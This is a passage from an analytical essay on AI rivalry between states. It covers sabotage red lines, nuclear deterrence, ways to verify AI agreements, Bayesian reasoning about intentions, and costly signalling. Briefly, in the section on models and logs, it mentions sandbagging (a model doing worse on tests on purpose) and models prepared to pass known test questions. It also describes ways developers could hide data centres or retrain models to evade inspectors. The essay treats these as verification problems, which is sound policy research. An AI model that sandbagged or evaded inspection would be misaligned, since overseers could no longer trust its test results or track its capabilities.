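The chance that a rival has no red line can make an attack more likely. Suppose the developer in the example thinks there is a 50% chance that the rival will never attack, and that otherwise the line is equally likely to be at any of the ten steps. The risk of attack is then 1/20 at the first step and rises to only 1/11 at the last, so the developer takes all ten. The total risk of attack rises from 40% to 50%, even though the rival is more tolerant on average.

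In his paper for the same collection, Fearon argues that governments have less to fear from a rival's lead than many suppose, at least if they have nuclear weapons. To escape nuclear deterrence, the leader would need either a first strike that destroyed the other side's weapons or a nearly perfect defence. A first strike would have to find submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and hidden stores all at once. It would take thousands of uncertain steps that nobody could rehearse, and the target could make it harder with decoys. A defence would have to stop missiles that change course unpredictably and small nuclear devices smuggled in beforehand. Fearon notes that governments fail to stop drug smuggling despite great efforts.

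He uses North Korea to illustrate how little economic size matters once a state has nuclear weapons. Its economy is tiny next to that of the United States, yet its nuclear forces make it quite secure against invasion. By the same reasoning, an AI leader that grew enormously rich still could not safely invade a nuclear power.

Fearon compares a conflict before nuclear weapons to a wrestling match, which the stronger side tends to win. He compares a conflict between nuclear powers to an auction, in which each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear escalation, and a weaker side that cares more can outbid a stronger one. If so, an AI lead would add to a state's capability in a contest that depends largely on resolve, and inspectors who measured the lead exactly still could not tell which side was likely to win.

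Fearon has no answer to an AI that could brainwash or extort a country's leaders, though he thinks this unlikely. He also accepts that AI might weaken a nuclear deterrent as it is deployed today, and that the arms race to restore it would be dangerous too. Hendrycks and Khoja think sole possession of superintelligence might undermine nuclear deterrence altogether. Neither side can test its claim. Because nobody can rehearse a first strike, a country that leads in AI should be reluctant to try one, but a frightened rival can't be sure the strike would fail. That rival could still hide and disperse its weapons instead of attacking a data centre, and Fearon gives good reasons to think this would work.

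The saboteur also faces a hidden red line, because it doesn't know how much sabotage the other state would tolerate before retaliating. Mueller is sure that some attacks would be too small or too ambiguous to risk a nuclear response, but he expects both states to be uncertain in advance about where the threshold lies. If the government under attack doesn't know its own threshold, it can't disclose it, even if it is honest.

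States could instead try to make sabotage pointless. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, propose deterring conflict by making the AI industry more resilient. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, also prefers resilience and mutual restraint to threats of preventive war. Resilience may persuade the rival that an attack would achieve nothing, which removes the red line. But it also reduces the developer's loss from an attack. In the ten-step example, if the rival would attack anyway, cutting that loss from 5 to 2 raises the risk of crossing the line from 40% to 70%, so a little resilience could be worse than none.

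Supporters of MAIM also object that a rival might see some ways of fortifying AI projects as a drastic escalation. Mueller replies in effect that most protective measures add little offensive power and so give a rival little reason to feel insecure. He seems right about spare data centres and better detection of hackers. A buried data centre that no missile could reach would be more alarming, because a rival that had relied on being able to stop the project would lose its last means of doing so.

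### Clear lines and vague ones

A government that wants a rival to respect its red line must decide how precisely to describe it. Mueller argues that an explicit line can make a threat of retaliation more credible, but also lets an opponent safely come right up to it, when a vaguer threat might have kept the opponent well away. Leaders also dislike rigid commitments, and he notes that American and Russian leaders have often failed to carry out such threats over the past decade.

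In the ten-step example, vagueness helps a rival with a distant line, such as step 8, because the developer stops after four steps instead of seven. It hurts a rival with a near line, such as step 3, because the developer crosses it and provokes an attack that neither side wanted. The best arrangement would be for rivals with lines at the first four steps to announce them truthfully and for all others to keep silent. A developer that heard nothing would then know that four steps were safe. It would stop there, because the fifth would carry a 1/6 risk of crossing the line, and nobody would attack. But a rival with its line at step 8 would still gain by claiming step 3, so the arrangement would collapse if announcements cost nothing.

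Hendrycks and Khoja defend some vagueness but agree that "AGI" is too vague to work as a threshold. American generals have indicated that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response, without saying how destructive, and no rival has taken down the US power grid. They add that laws commonly use loose terms such as "reasonable" and still constrain behaviour.

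Neither comparison fits AI development well. Courts decide what was reasonable and both parties must accept the ruling, but no court would decide whether an American laboratory had begun a recursion. An attack that blacked out a country would be a single, unmistakable act, while a company can automate its research gradually and for ordinary commercial reasons.

The power grid example also depends on severe punishment, because vagueness keeps a developer far from the line only if an attack would do it great harm. If the harm is 2 instead of 5, the developer takes seven steps when the rival says nothing. A rival with its line at step 8 then gains nothing by staying silent, and rivals with earlier lines have to attack. Vague lines therefore suit nuclear threats better than threats of limited sabotage, which is where MAIM would start.

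Hendrycks and Khoja want governments to start with loosely defined red lines and clarify them through continuing talks. Miles Brundage, another contributor to Kreps and colleagues, wants states to agree on safety and security standards first and reserve threats of force for extreme violations. He thinks pre-emptive strikes become likely partly because no such standards exist. A shared standard would give developers and inspectors the same list of steps to count, but it would not reveal the point at which a government would actually act.

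## What chips, weights and training runs reveal about plans

A government could know its rival's red lines and still be wrong about what the rival planned to do with its own AI. If the United States and China let inspectors into each other's data centres, the inspectors would learn mainly about capability, but some of their findings would also be evidence about intentions.

### How evidence changes a belief

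Suppose a government thinks there is a 30% chance that its rival is aggressive, meaning that the rival would use an AI lead to threaten the government's survival, and a 70% chance that the rival is peaceful. Inspectors find that the rival has an enormous cluster of AI chips. The probability that an aggressive rival would have built one is 95%, but a peaceful rival would have done so with probability 90%, because it wants the same chips for business and research.

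Among 1,000 rivals like this one, 285 of the 300 aggressive ones would have a cluster, as would 630 of the 700 peaceful ones. Of these 915 rivals with a cluster, 285, or 31%, would be aggressive. Discovering the cluster therefore raises the government's estimate of the chance that its rival is aggressive by one percentage point, from 30% to 31%.

Suppose the inspectors instead find a training run that taught a model to carry out offensive cyber operations. If 60% of aggressive rivals and 10% of peaceful ones would do this, inspectors would find such a run in 180 aggressive rivals and 70 peaceful ones. The estimated chance that the rival is aggressive rises to 180 out of 250, or 72%.

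Both results follow from Bayes' rule. The odds of aggression start at 3 to 7, and a discovery multiplies them by the ratio of the two rates, which is about 1.06 for the cluster and 6 for the training run. Evidence therefore changes the odds only to the extent that aggressive and peaceful actors would produce it at different rates. Greater precision doesn't help by itself, so the estimate would still be 31% if the inspectors counted every chip in the cluster correctly.

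Finding nothing can be informative too. If inspectors were certain to find any offensive cyber training run and found none, the estimate would drop from 30% to 16%.

The percentages are only illustrative, and officials would disagree about the real ones. An official who believed that every prudent state trains such models for its own defence would learn nothing about the rival's intentions from the discovery. If another thought that no peaceful state trains them, he would be certain that the rival was aggressive. Inspectors could settle whether the run took place, but the two officials would still disagree about what it showed.

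### Chips, workloads and training data

The **number and location of chips** are the easiest things to check. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, think physical inspections could start immediately if states allowed them. Inspectors would visit data centres, count the chips and install cameras to detect any removals. New chips could instead report their own location by measuring how quickly they exchange messages with servers around the world, but anyone who extracted a chip's secret key could fake its location.

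A chip count shows roughly how large a model a country could train, but very little about how the country will later use the chips. Their location might reveal slightly more, since chips on a missile base suggest a military purpose, but peaceful states also have armed forces.

**Workload records** list which jobs ran on which chips and for how long. Inspectors could use them to show that declared jobs left too little chip time for a forbidden training run. Suppose a data centre has 10,000 chips, which provide 7.2 million chip-hours in 30 days. If inspectors confirm how 95% of those hours were used, 360,000 a month remain unexplained. A forbidden run that needed 20 million chip-hours would take more than four and a half years in the unexplained time.

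Inspectors could confirm the records by rerunning a sample of jobs in a data centre that both sides trust, intercepting the data that passes between chips, or checking whether the building's power use matches the declared work. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, note that inspectors could fit some of the necessary devices to existing chips, but expect that states could get round such devices until there has been much more research and testing. Harack, Trager and colleagues, in *Verification for International AI Governance*, judge that states could not verify rules on data-centre computing today, but probably could after five years of serious effort.

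Even perfect records would mainly show how much computing went into a model. If a country suddenly used most of its chips for one secret training run, a rival might reasonably suspect a bid for a decisive lead. But a company late with its next product might do the same on a smaller scale.

**Training data and rewards** reveal more about what a developer wants. In reinforcement learning, a program scores what a model does, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. A developer that rewards a model for shutting down a simulated power grid evidently wants a model that can do this.

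Checking training data without exposing it is partly possible already. *AI Verification* (Harack, 2026) describes a demonstration in which the nonprofit OpenMined, the UK AI Security Institute and the AI company Anthropic inspected a piece of code together. They then ran it on private data from more than one of them, without anyone revealing its data to the others. Such checks rely on confidential computing, a set of security features in recent AI chips that keep data secret while a program uses it. A developer could use such a check to show that its training data contained no dangerous knowledge.

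Harack thinks confidential computing is good enough for commercial models. However, industry did not design it to withstand an attack by the United States or China, and he would not rely on it against either. Inspectors must also verify that the data is real. Baker and colleagues list how to detect code and data that a developer has prepared to fool a check as an unsolved problem.

Evidence of offensive training also becomes less informative as more peaceful rivals do such training. A company that wants to protect power grids may train a model to attack simulated ones, so that it can find their weaknesses first. If 40% of peaceful rivals did this instead of 10%, discovering an offensive cyber run would raise the government's estimate of the chance that a rival is hostile from 30% to only 39%.

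### Models, logs and people

Inspectors could examine the **model weights** and test what the model can do, but they would first need to know that they had the right model. A digital fingerprint could show that the weights match those of the model the developer trained or put into use. Scher and Thiergart expect basic versions of this soon, but doubt that existing chips are secure enough against a well-resourced state. They also warn that the science of testing models is at an early stage.

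Harack points out that a developer that knew the test questions in advance could prepare its model to pass them. The inspecting state might also have to keep its questions secret because a test of a model's knowledge of biological weapons could itself contain dangerous knowledge. Harack and colleagues list sandbagging, where a model does worse on a test than it could, among the open problems.

An honest test result shows what a model can do and may also show what it tends to do, such as whether it refuses to attack a hospital or follows its developer's published specification. But the developer can train another copy to behave differently, and the government that decides how to use the model may be willing to do things the model refuses to do.

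Test results may also add less than they seem to. Suppose inspectors have found the offensive cyber run, and then find that the model is good at offensive cyber operations. A model with that training would be good at them whoever had trained it, so the estimated chance of aggression should stay close to 72%. If inspectors treated the test result as independent evidence of the same strength, they would multiply the odds by 6 again and wrongly raise the estimate to 94%.

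**Deployment logs** record who used a model and what for. They could support a claim that a model had served only civilian customers, or that nobody had used it against foreign networks. Scher and Thiergart consider this kind of monitoring difficult because inspectors would have to know about every running copy. They suggest using strong security to keep the weights inside a data centre, then monitoring it closely. This would not work for a model inside a drone or missile. Harack and colleagues expect detailed rules on AI weapons to remain hard to verify even after five years of work.

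Logs are better evidence of intentions than chip counts because they show what the rival has chosen to do. Repeated attempts to break into the other side's early-warning radars would be hard to explain as routine. Clean logs are weaker evidence, because a government that planned to act only once its lead was decisive would leave the same logs as one that planned to do nothing.

**Staff interviews and whistleblowers** could expose almost any kind of violation. Baker and colleagues consider both relatively simple and well tested in other fields, so states could start using them without waiting for new technology. It is uncertain how well they would work, because that depends on how many people know about a violation, how loyal those people are and how well they lie. A government might also stop employees from contacting inspectors, so *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil,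 Reed and colleagues, 2024) suggests regular in-person interviews.

An insider can reveal more than many instruments. Coe and Vaynman (2019) recount in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* that Iraq hid most of its biological weapons programme, and parts of its nuclear programme, for years after the 1991 Gulf War. This work came to light only after Saddam Hussein's son-in-law defected over a family quarrel.

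An insider can also report a conversation that no instrument would record. If a senior official heard leaders agree to use an AI lead to disarm their rival, the official's testimony could raise the estimated probability of such a plan from 30% to near certainty. However, engineers at an AI company are unlikely to hear such conversations, and the people who do are usually the most loyal and best guarded in the state. A defector may also exaggerate to seem more valuable.

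### What inspectors can miss

The rival may have undeclared systems. Wasil and colleagues describe several ways to hide a data centre. Its owner could put it underground and release its heat into a large body of water, or place it inside a power plant, where heavy energy use would attract less attention. A country could avoid customs records by making its own chips or using old ones, and could spread the computing over many small sites.

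An inspection that finds nothing is less reassuring when a rival may have hidden sites. If inspectors would find only half of all offensive cyber runs, finding none lowers the government's estimate that the rival is aggressive from 30% to 24%, rather than to the 16% it would reach if they could find every run. An aggressive rival also has more reason than a peaceful one to hide its runs. If aggressive rivals hid so many that inspectors would find a run in only 10% of them, the same rate as among peaceful rivals, the government would learn nothing about intentions from either result.

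A developer can also **retrain a model after inspectors have tested it**, which may take far less computing than the original training. In the data centre with 360,000 unexplained chip-hours a month, a retraining job that needed 100,000 would fit easily, although the big forbidden run would not. Inspectors could compare fingerprints and see that the weights had changed, but developers often update their models for ordinary reasons, so inspectors could infer little from the change alone. If a developer copied the weights to a hidden site and retrained the copy, the original's fingerprint would stay the same.

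The use of a model can change even if its weights don't. A developer could connect the same model to a weapon or give it new instructions. Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, notes that reasoning models can also gain new abilities without another training run when they have more computing power to work on a problem. Daley also stresses that if inspectors discover a forbidden run only after the developer has finished and copied the model, the discovery is still informative but comes too late to serve as a warning.

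Continuous monitoring would help detect retraining, but it can't reveal plans that leaders haven't written down or decisions they haven't made, and the leaders who will control a powerful AI system in five years may not be in office yet.

Harack and colleagues find this problem in agreements to share AI chips or knowledge. A state could verify that it had received the chips, but the sender would still worry about what the receiver might do with them later. They expect this risk to remain the main obstacle after five years of work on verification, and they think the sender has to find it tolerable.

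### When civilian and military systems look the same

Inspectors can infer purpose more easily from some technologies than from others. Missile silos are large, stay in one place and have little civilian use. A fermenter, in Daley's example, may produce beer, vaccines or biological weapons. Like a silo, a large AI cluster is a big, fixed site, and it draws a lot of power. But it may run a chatbot, a drug-discovery project and an intelligence programme in the same week.

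Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, in their paper for Kreps and colleagues, argue that AI falls in a "dead zone" for arms control. Its civilian and military uses are almost indistinguishable, so inspectors need deep access to tell them apart. But AI is part of so many military and commercial activities that this access would expose secrets far beyond what the agreement covers.

They therefore reject proposals for an AI version of the International Atomic Energy Agency, the body that inspects nuclear sites. Nuclear inspectors also face dual use, since a plant that enriches uranium for power stations can enrich it for bombs. But nuclear plants are fairly isolated from the rest of a country's economy and armed forces, so an inspector who visits one learns little about tanks or aircraft. Someone inspecting a leading AI model might learn about many weapons and industries at once.

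Vaynman and Volpe propose making military AI easier to recognise. Leading states and companies would form an "AI cartel" and agree that military systems must use distinct hardware, safety protocols or technical markers. Companies might join to gain access to government contracts and avoid being excluded from valuable markets. Rival governments would benefit because each could observe more of the other's military AI without searching every civilian system.

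Such markers would make some evidence more informative. If military systems had to use special chips, inspectors who counted those chips would learn how much AI a rival had given its armed forces. But an aggressive state could run a secret military project on ordinary chips, so the states in the cartel would still need some way to check the civilian sector. Markers also wouldn't separate aggressive uses from peaceful ones, since a marked system might control missile defences and an unmarked commercial model might help to plan a coup abroad.

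The technical reports are more optimistic about access than Vaynman and Volpe, who think effective checks on leading models would probably require states to disclose algorithms and training data. Harack and colleagues think states could instead build a secure data centre under joint control, where agreed code would examine the secret data and release only the result. This would make the dead zone much smaller, but only if states trusted the hardware with their most valuable secrets.

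### Access that exposes secrets

Coe and Vaynman give a reason why rivals could reach an agreement without knowing each other's intentions. If inspectors would catch any cheating at once, and the other side could respond, even a rival that wanted to dominate would gain nothing by trying. They argue that some level of inspection would always be enough to deter cheating in this way if inspection had no harmful side effects.

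Inspectors may learn things that would help their own side in a war. An agreement must give them enough access to deter cheating, but not so much that their government would be better off attacking. Coe and Vaynman call this the transparency–security trade-off.

In the earlier bargaining example, A expects 0.5 from a war and B expects 0.35, so B can give A at most 0.65 in a peaceful settlement. Suppose B will cheat unless inspectors have at least a 60% chance of catching it. Inspectors with enough access to do this would also learn where A should strike, which would raise A's chance of winning by 0.18. War would then be worth 0.68 to A, more than the 0.65 B could offer. The two sides therefore cannot reach an agreement, because A would attack if it had this much access and B would cheat if A had less.

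If better-designed inspections gave the same 60% chance of detection while raising A's chance of winning by only 0.09, war would be worth 0.59 to A. B could offer more than that, so an agreement would be possible. American and Soviet negotiators achieved something like this in the 1980s. The United States first proposed inspections of missile sites "anytime, anywhere", then realised it couldn't accept Soviet inspectors on those terms either. Their 1987 treaty relied on more limited access. At one factory, a sensor could show whether a missile leaving the site was of a banned type without revealing the design of the permitted ones.

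Britain opposed inspections of its forces in the early 1930s partly because its stocks of war material had become dangerously low. If France had found out, it might have stopped relying on Britain's promise to defend it. In an appendix, Coe and Vaynman show that a state in their model refuses access when there is no arms control deal, even though its rival already knows that it is arming. It refuses only because access would weaken it in a conflict.

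Daley argues that better technology can expose more sensitive information, although it might also let inspectors detect more while seeing less. He considers an agreement under which the United States and China would declare every training run above a certain size in advance. AI could analyse the declarations to help detect cheating. But combined with satellite images, power use and hiring records, the same declarations might also reveal how fast a laboratory was working or how quickly a country could mobilise its chips.

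Daley describes a possible feedback loop. A state that fears such inferences hands over less data, which leaves its rival less certain that it is complying. The rival's domestic opponents of the agreement use this uncertainty to demand stricter checks, which make the first state more afraid of spying. Better monitoring technology can therefore reduce the range of terms both states would accept.

In the bargaining example, suppose the improved inspections are in place and A acquires AI that extracts twice as much military information from the same records. A's chance of winning rises by 0.18 again instead of 0.09, and the agreement fails. But if the new AI also made the records twice as useful for detecting cheating, B could hand over half as many, which would return the rise to 0.09 without weakening detection. Daley's warning therefore applies when the AI improves spying more than it improves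 detection. It applies especially to records that B has already handed over, because B can't take them back when A's AI gets better.

Daley proposes separating evidence of compliance from other secrets and letting the inspected state check what the inspectors collected and kept. He admits that nobody has shown this can work for advanced AI against a hostile state. It also would not settle how much doubt is acceptable. In early 1963, the Soviet Union offered three inspections a year to verify a ban on nuclear tests, and the United States wanted seven. These numbers reflected how much uncertainty each government would tolerate, rather than seismology. The treaty signed that year did not cover underground tests.

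### Iran and Iraq

In Iran, inspectors measured nuclear material for years while governments disagreed about what it was for. The IAEA estimated that on 13 June 2025 Iran had about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60%. Most power reactors use uranium enriched to less than 5%, and bomb makers want about 90%. Iran said its programme was peaceful. Tulsi Gabbard, the US director of national intelligence, had told Congress in March that Iran was not building a nuclear weapon and that its supreme leader had not reauthorised the weapons programme he suspended in 2003. Israel's government believed Iran was moving towards a bomb and attacked on 13 June. The United States bombed three Iranian nuclear sites nine days later.

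The uranium was some evidence of intentions, because a state that wanted only electricity would hardly have needed to enrich so much uranium to such a high level. But Iran might have produced the same stockpile to build a bomb, to be able to build one later, or to trade for relief from sanctions. Inspectors could not have distinguished these aims by measuring the stockpile more accurately, and if Iran's leader had not yet decided whether to build a bomb, there was no decision for them to find.

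After the attacks, inspectors could no longer measure the material either. Iran suspended cooperation with the IAEA in July 2025, and in November the agency reported that it still could not verify the stockpile.

Inspectors in Iraq had difficulty showing that there was nothing to find. Iraq had suspended its nuclear, biological and chemical weapons programmes by 1996, but in 2002 American intelligence agencies concluded that it was still pursuing such weapons. Coe and Vaynman say that this conclusion rested almost entirely on presumption. Analysts knew that Iraq was skilled at concealment, so they didn't expect to find direct evidence even if the programmes continued. If analysts expect inspectors to find nothing whether or not a programme exists, they learn nothing from a clean inspection. UN inspectors returned in November 2002 and found no stockpiles, but the United States invaded the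 following March.

American officials treated Iraq's record of obstruction as evidence that it had forbidden weapons. Suppose an official initially thought there was a 50% chance that Iraq had such weapons, and that it had a 90% chance of obstructing inspectors if it had them and a 20% chance if it did not. Seeing obstruction would raise the official's estimate that Iraq had the weapons from 50% to 82%.

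However, Saddam had another reason to obstruct. The United States was trying to help his opponents overthrow him, and the CIA had placed agents in earlier inspection teams. Inspectors wanted to search palaces where he lived and question the security office that protected him, because that office had also hidden Iraq's weapons programmes. Almost all the visits that Iraq obstructed involved sites of this kind. If there was an 80% chance that Iraq would obstruct inspectors even without weapons, the obstruction should have raised the official's belief that Iraq had weapons only to 53%.

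The American-led team that searched Iraq after the invasion concluded that Saddam planned to resume his weapons programmes once sanctions ended. A complete inspection in early 2003 could have shown that he had no such weapons without revealing this plan. Coe and Vaynman think permanent and very intrusive inspections would still have satisfied Washington and avoided the war, since inspectors would have seen any attempt to restart the programmes. But those inspections would have put Saddam at risk, because he would have had to let inspectors into the buildings where he was easiest to kill.

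## How costly signals show resolve

Inspectors can't see how much a government would risk over AI, and the government's own claims are cheap talk that an irresolute government could make just as easily. But a resolute government may be willing to send a **costly signal**, an act that requires more sacrifice than an irresolute government would accept.

The economist Thomas Schelling worked on this problem in the 1950s, when the United States had promised to defend allies around the world and needed its enemies to believe those promises. His answer, as Reiter (2025) recounts in *Tied Hands and the Search for Credibility*, was that a state can tie its own hands, making it very hard to back down.

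Fearon (1997), in *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests*, distinguished two kinds of costly signal. A leader who **ties hands** sets up a penalty that he will face only if he goes back on his word. He might promise voters to respond to an attack, for example, knowing that they will punish him if he does nothing. A leader who **sinks costs** spends money at once, for instance by mobilising troops, and doesn't get it back whatever he does next.

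### Defending a limit on training

Suppose two states have agreed to limit the size of training runs, and one of them, the challenger, is thinking of breaking the limit. The other, the defender, can give way or fight, perhaps by sabotaging the challenger's data centres. A fight would save the limit with probability 0.6 and subtract 5 from the defender's payoff whether or not it succeeded.

A resolute defender values the limit at 10. A fight is worth 0.6 × 10 − 5 = 1 to it, so it would rather fight than give way and get 0. An irresolute defender values the limit at 3. A fight is worth 0.6 × 3 − 5 = −3.2 to it, so it gives way. The challenger would back down if it expected a fight, but it thinks the defender is probably irresolute, so without a signal it breaks the limit. If the defender is resolute, the two fight.

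Now suppose the defender can first waste 4 in public. If this convinces the challenger, a resolute defender ends up with 10 − 4 = 6 instead of the 1 it would get from a fight. An irresolute defender would end up with 3 − 4 = −1 instead of 0. Only a resolute defender would waste the money, so the challenger can conclude that a defender that does so will fight. Game theorists call this a **separating equilibrium**, because the two types behave differently and so reveal which they are. Any sunk cost between 3 and 9 has this effect. Below 3, an irresolute defender would be willing to pay too, and above 9, a resolute one would rather fight.

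The defender's leader could instead promise publicly to fight, so that he would lose 4 in support by giving way. A resolute defender would fight anyway, so the penalty makes no difference to it. But an irresolute defender would now lose 4 by giving way and only 3.2 by fighting, so it would fight too, as it would with any penalty above 3.2. Since both types would fight, the challenger can back down without knowing which it faces. A public promise can be both a commitment and a signal. Martin (2010) notes in *International Institutions* that scholars had often confused the two before Fearon separated them.

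The promise also reveals the defender's type only if the challenger is likely enough to go ahead regardless. If the chance of this is one in two, the promise is worth 0.5 × 3 − 0.5 × 3.2 = −0.1 to an irresolute defender, which does better to stay silent, so only a resolute defender makes the promise. If the chance is one in four, the promise is worth 0.75 × 3 − 0.25 × 3.2 = 1.45 to an irresolute defender, so both types make it, and both fight if the challenger goes ahead.

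In that last case, the two sides fight a quarter of the time, whichever type the defender is. With a sunk cost of 4 instead, an irresolute defender would neither incur the cost nor fight, so the overall risk of fighting would be lower. But both types of defender prefer the promise. A resolute defender expects 7.75 from the promise and 3.75 from the sunk cost, while an irresolute one expects 1.45 and 0. In Fearon's model, too, leaders do better on average by tying hands, even though this creates a greater risk of war. He also found that leaders never bluff with either signal, meaning that they never incur or create a cost and then give way.

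### When a resolute state won't pay

The sunk cost worked above because being believed was worth 9 to the resolute defender and only 3 to the irresolute one. It fails if the resolute defender has less to gain from being believed than the irresolute one.

In the earlier case, A makes a final offer to a B with a 0.4 chance of winning. If B is resolute, with a fighting cost of 0.05, and A believes it is, A offers 0.35. If A doesn't believe it, A offers 0.10 and B fights, but fighting is also worth 0.35 to B on average. A resolute B therefore gets the same whether A believes it or not, and won't spend even 0.01 on a signal. An irresolute B, with a fighting cost of 0.3, gets 0.10 if A recognises it and 0.35 if A mistakes it for a resolute one, so it would spend up to 0.25 to look resolute. B therefore can't prove its resolve by wasting money, even though proof would prevent a wasteful fight, because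 A would get all the benefit of avoiding the fight.

Sunk costs can also fail to show resolve when the challenger backs down. Suppose both types of defender value the limit on training at 10, but a fight costs the resolute type 5 and the irresolute type 9. The irresolute type would get 6 − 9 = −3 from a fight, so it still gives way. Being believed is worth 9 to the resolute type, which would otherwise get 1 from fighting, and 10 to the irresolute type, which would otherwise get nothing. The irresolute type would therefore accept any sunk cost that the resolute type would accept.

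Wasting money is therefore a better way for a government to show that it cares a great deal about AI than to show that a conflict would hurt it little. If a conflict would hurt it little, the government might do better to let its rival see why. For example, if it has spare data centres and a year's supply of chips, inspectors can count them.

A public promise can help B even when A makes a final offer. Suppose B's leader promises never to accept less than 0.35, and would lose 0.3 by breaking the promise. Even an irresolute B would now rather fight than accept less, so A offers 0.35 to be sure of keeping 0.65. But if A's leader has also promised his voters at least 0.7, with the same penalty, the two promises add up to 1.05 and no division of the prize can satisfy both.

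### Four kinds of cost

Sunk costs fall on the sender when it signals, whatever it does next, while tied hands impose costs later that depend on what the sender does. Quek (2020), in *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms*, points out that timing and dependence on later actions can combine in four ways, and that scholars had studied only these two. He calls the others installment costs and reducible costs.

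| Mechanism | When the sender pays | Does the cost depend on later conduct? | Example in AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sunk cost | Now | No | A government cancels an order for its rival's chips and forfeits the deposit |
| Installment cost | Later | No | It commits itself to paying a permanent staff to monitor the rival's training runs |
| Reducible cost | Now, with some of it offset later | Yes | It buys spare chips that would be useful only if a conflict cut off its supply |
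| Tied hands | Later | Yes | Its leader promises on television to retaliate if the rival breaks a limit on training |

Most real signals combine several of these costs. If the United States builds a nuclear base in an allied country, the construction is a sunk cost and the upkeep an installment cost. Quek estimates from official budgets that a NATO base with 20 warheads costs about $260 million a year to maintain, while the special storage at existing airbases cost $384 million in total to build. The yearly spending may be better evidence of American resolve than the construction was, but an ally or enemy has to guess whether Washington will keep paying. A monitoring programme for AI would have the same weakness, since next year's budget could end it.

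Reducible costs reduce the sender's loss from carrying out its threat. A state might pay for part of a war in advance, build shelters that would save lives in one, or raise taxes for defence and hope that voters approve if war comes. In the training-limit example, suppose the defender spends 4 on spare chips, which would be worth 4 in a fight and nothing otherwise. If the challenger backs down, the chips are wasted, so an irresolute defender wouldn't buy them just to look tough. If an irresolute defender did buy them and the challenger went ahead anyway, the defender would lose 4 by giving way and only 3.2 by fighting. The purchase therefore gives the challenger two reasons to expect a fight, one from each of Fearon's methods.

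Quek thinks this helps to explain why states so often send signals like President Kennedy's moves in the Berlin crisis of 1961, which the political scientist Robert Jervis observed were cheap and did little for America's military position. Kennedy had started a civil defence programme and planned fallout shelters, which would have reduced the harm from a war even if they did nothing to win it. In the Cuban crisis a year later, he evacuated the families of American personnel from the base at Guantánamo. Soviet military intelligence also reported that American hospitals had orders to prepare for casualties, and Khrushchev saw this report just before he wrote his letter of 26 October proposing a settlement.

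It is hard to say how much the hospitals mattered. Khrushchev learned from the same batch of intelligence that American forces had gone on a higher alert, and an American journalist had let slip to Soviet agents that an invasion of Cuba might be close. Historians can't rerun the crisis without one of these reports, so political scientists have turned to experiments.

### Testing signals on people

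In December 2017 Quek recruited 1,707 American adults through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. Each read that Country X had threatened to go to war unless Country Z withdrew from a disputed territory. Quek randomly varied which of the four mechanisms the threat involved and whether its cost was 0, 2 or 10, on a scale from "costless" to "extremely costly". Participants then rated how likely X was to carry out the threat if Z stayed, from 0 (very unlikely) to 6 (very likely). The average ratings were:

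| Mechanism | Cost of 0 | Cost of 2 | Cost of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sunk cost | 3.42 | 2.99 | 4.27 |
| Tied hands | 4.45 | 4.18 | 4.91 |
| Installment cost | 4.00 | 3.85 | 4.35 |
| Reducible cost | 3.11 | 4.04 | 4.95 |

A high sunk cost clearly made a threat more believable than a free threat (*p* < 0.001). A high penalty for backing down did too, though the evidence was weaker (*p* = 0.035). For a high installment cost, the difference could easily have been chance (*p* = 0.147). A low cost did not significantly help with any of these three mechanisms. With reducible costs, both the low and the high cost made a clear difference.

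The failure of low-cost signals fits the theory quite well. In the example of the training limit, a sunk cost of 2 is no evidence of resolve because an irresolute defender would incur it too. Fearon had also conjectured that a small signal might suggest that the sender wasn't resolute enough to send a larger one. A government that makes a modest sacrifice to show its resolve over AI may therefore gain nothing.

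The participants were also sensitive to wording. A cost of 0 means the same thing under all four mechanisms, yet the average rating of a free threat ranged from 3.11 to 4.45. For every mechanism except reducible costs, this 1.34-point gap is larger than the effect of raising the cost from 0 to 10. Comparisons within each row are therefore more reliable than those between rows.

More worryingly, an earlier experiment found that receivers were equally likely to give way whether or not the sender had paid a sunk cost. In *Are Costly Signals More Credible*, Quek (2016) had people play a signalling game for money, either online or in a laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, and randomly made some senders more resolute than others. The resolute senders were more likely to pay the cost, as the theory predicts, but threats made without paying it succeeded 51% of the time online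 and 56% in the laboratory.

The cost in these games was 2 on a scale of 10, which later proved too low to impress people in the survey. But it was high enough, given the games' payoffs, to separate the types, so a receiver who reasoned as the theory assumes would have acted on it. The senders understood the signal better than the receivers did. In an AI crisis, a government might make what it sees as a painful sacrifice, such as giving up a large chip order, and wrongly assume that its rival understood it.

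The effect of a costly signal also depends on whether it is hostile or conciliatory. In *Quick on the Draw*, a survey experiment on a representative sample of Americans, people treated the mobilisation of a small part of another country's army as good evidence of hostility, but did not treat the withdrawal of even a large part as conciliatory. This makes it easier for a state to look resolute than to reassure a rival by the same mechanisms.

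### The price of backing down

An **audience cost** is the political damage a leader suffers at home for backing down. Fearon argued in 1994 that democracies face higher audience costs than authoritarian states, which makes democracies' threats more believable. Later work suggests that authoritarian leaders can face them too, which matters for whether Xi can make believable public promises about AI.

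Survey experiments generally find that the public punishes leaders who back down from threats. In the best-known one, published by Michael Tomz in 2007, Americans thought worse of a president who threatened to use force and then backed down than of one who stayed out of the dispute. Joshua Kertzer and Ryan Brutger later showed that people also dislike some leaders for making the threat at all. Leaders face that disapproval even if they carry out the threat, so it doesn't commit them to following through.

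The historical evidence for audience costs is weaker. Marc Trachtenberg examined a dozen crises between great powers and found "little evidence" that audience costs had played a crucial role in any of them. Jack Snyder and Erica Borghard were similarly sceptical in 2011. These findings don't contradict the surveys, because voters may be ready to punish a leader even if the foreign government doesn't notice or care. Leaders may also avoid promises they expect to regret.

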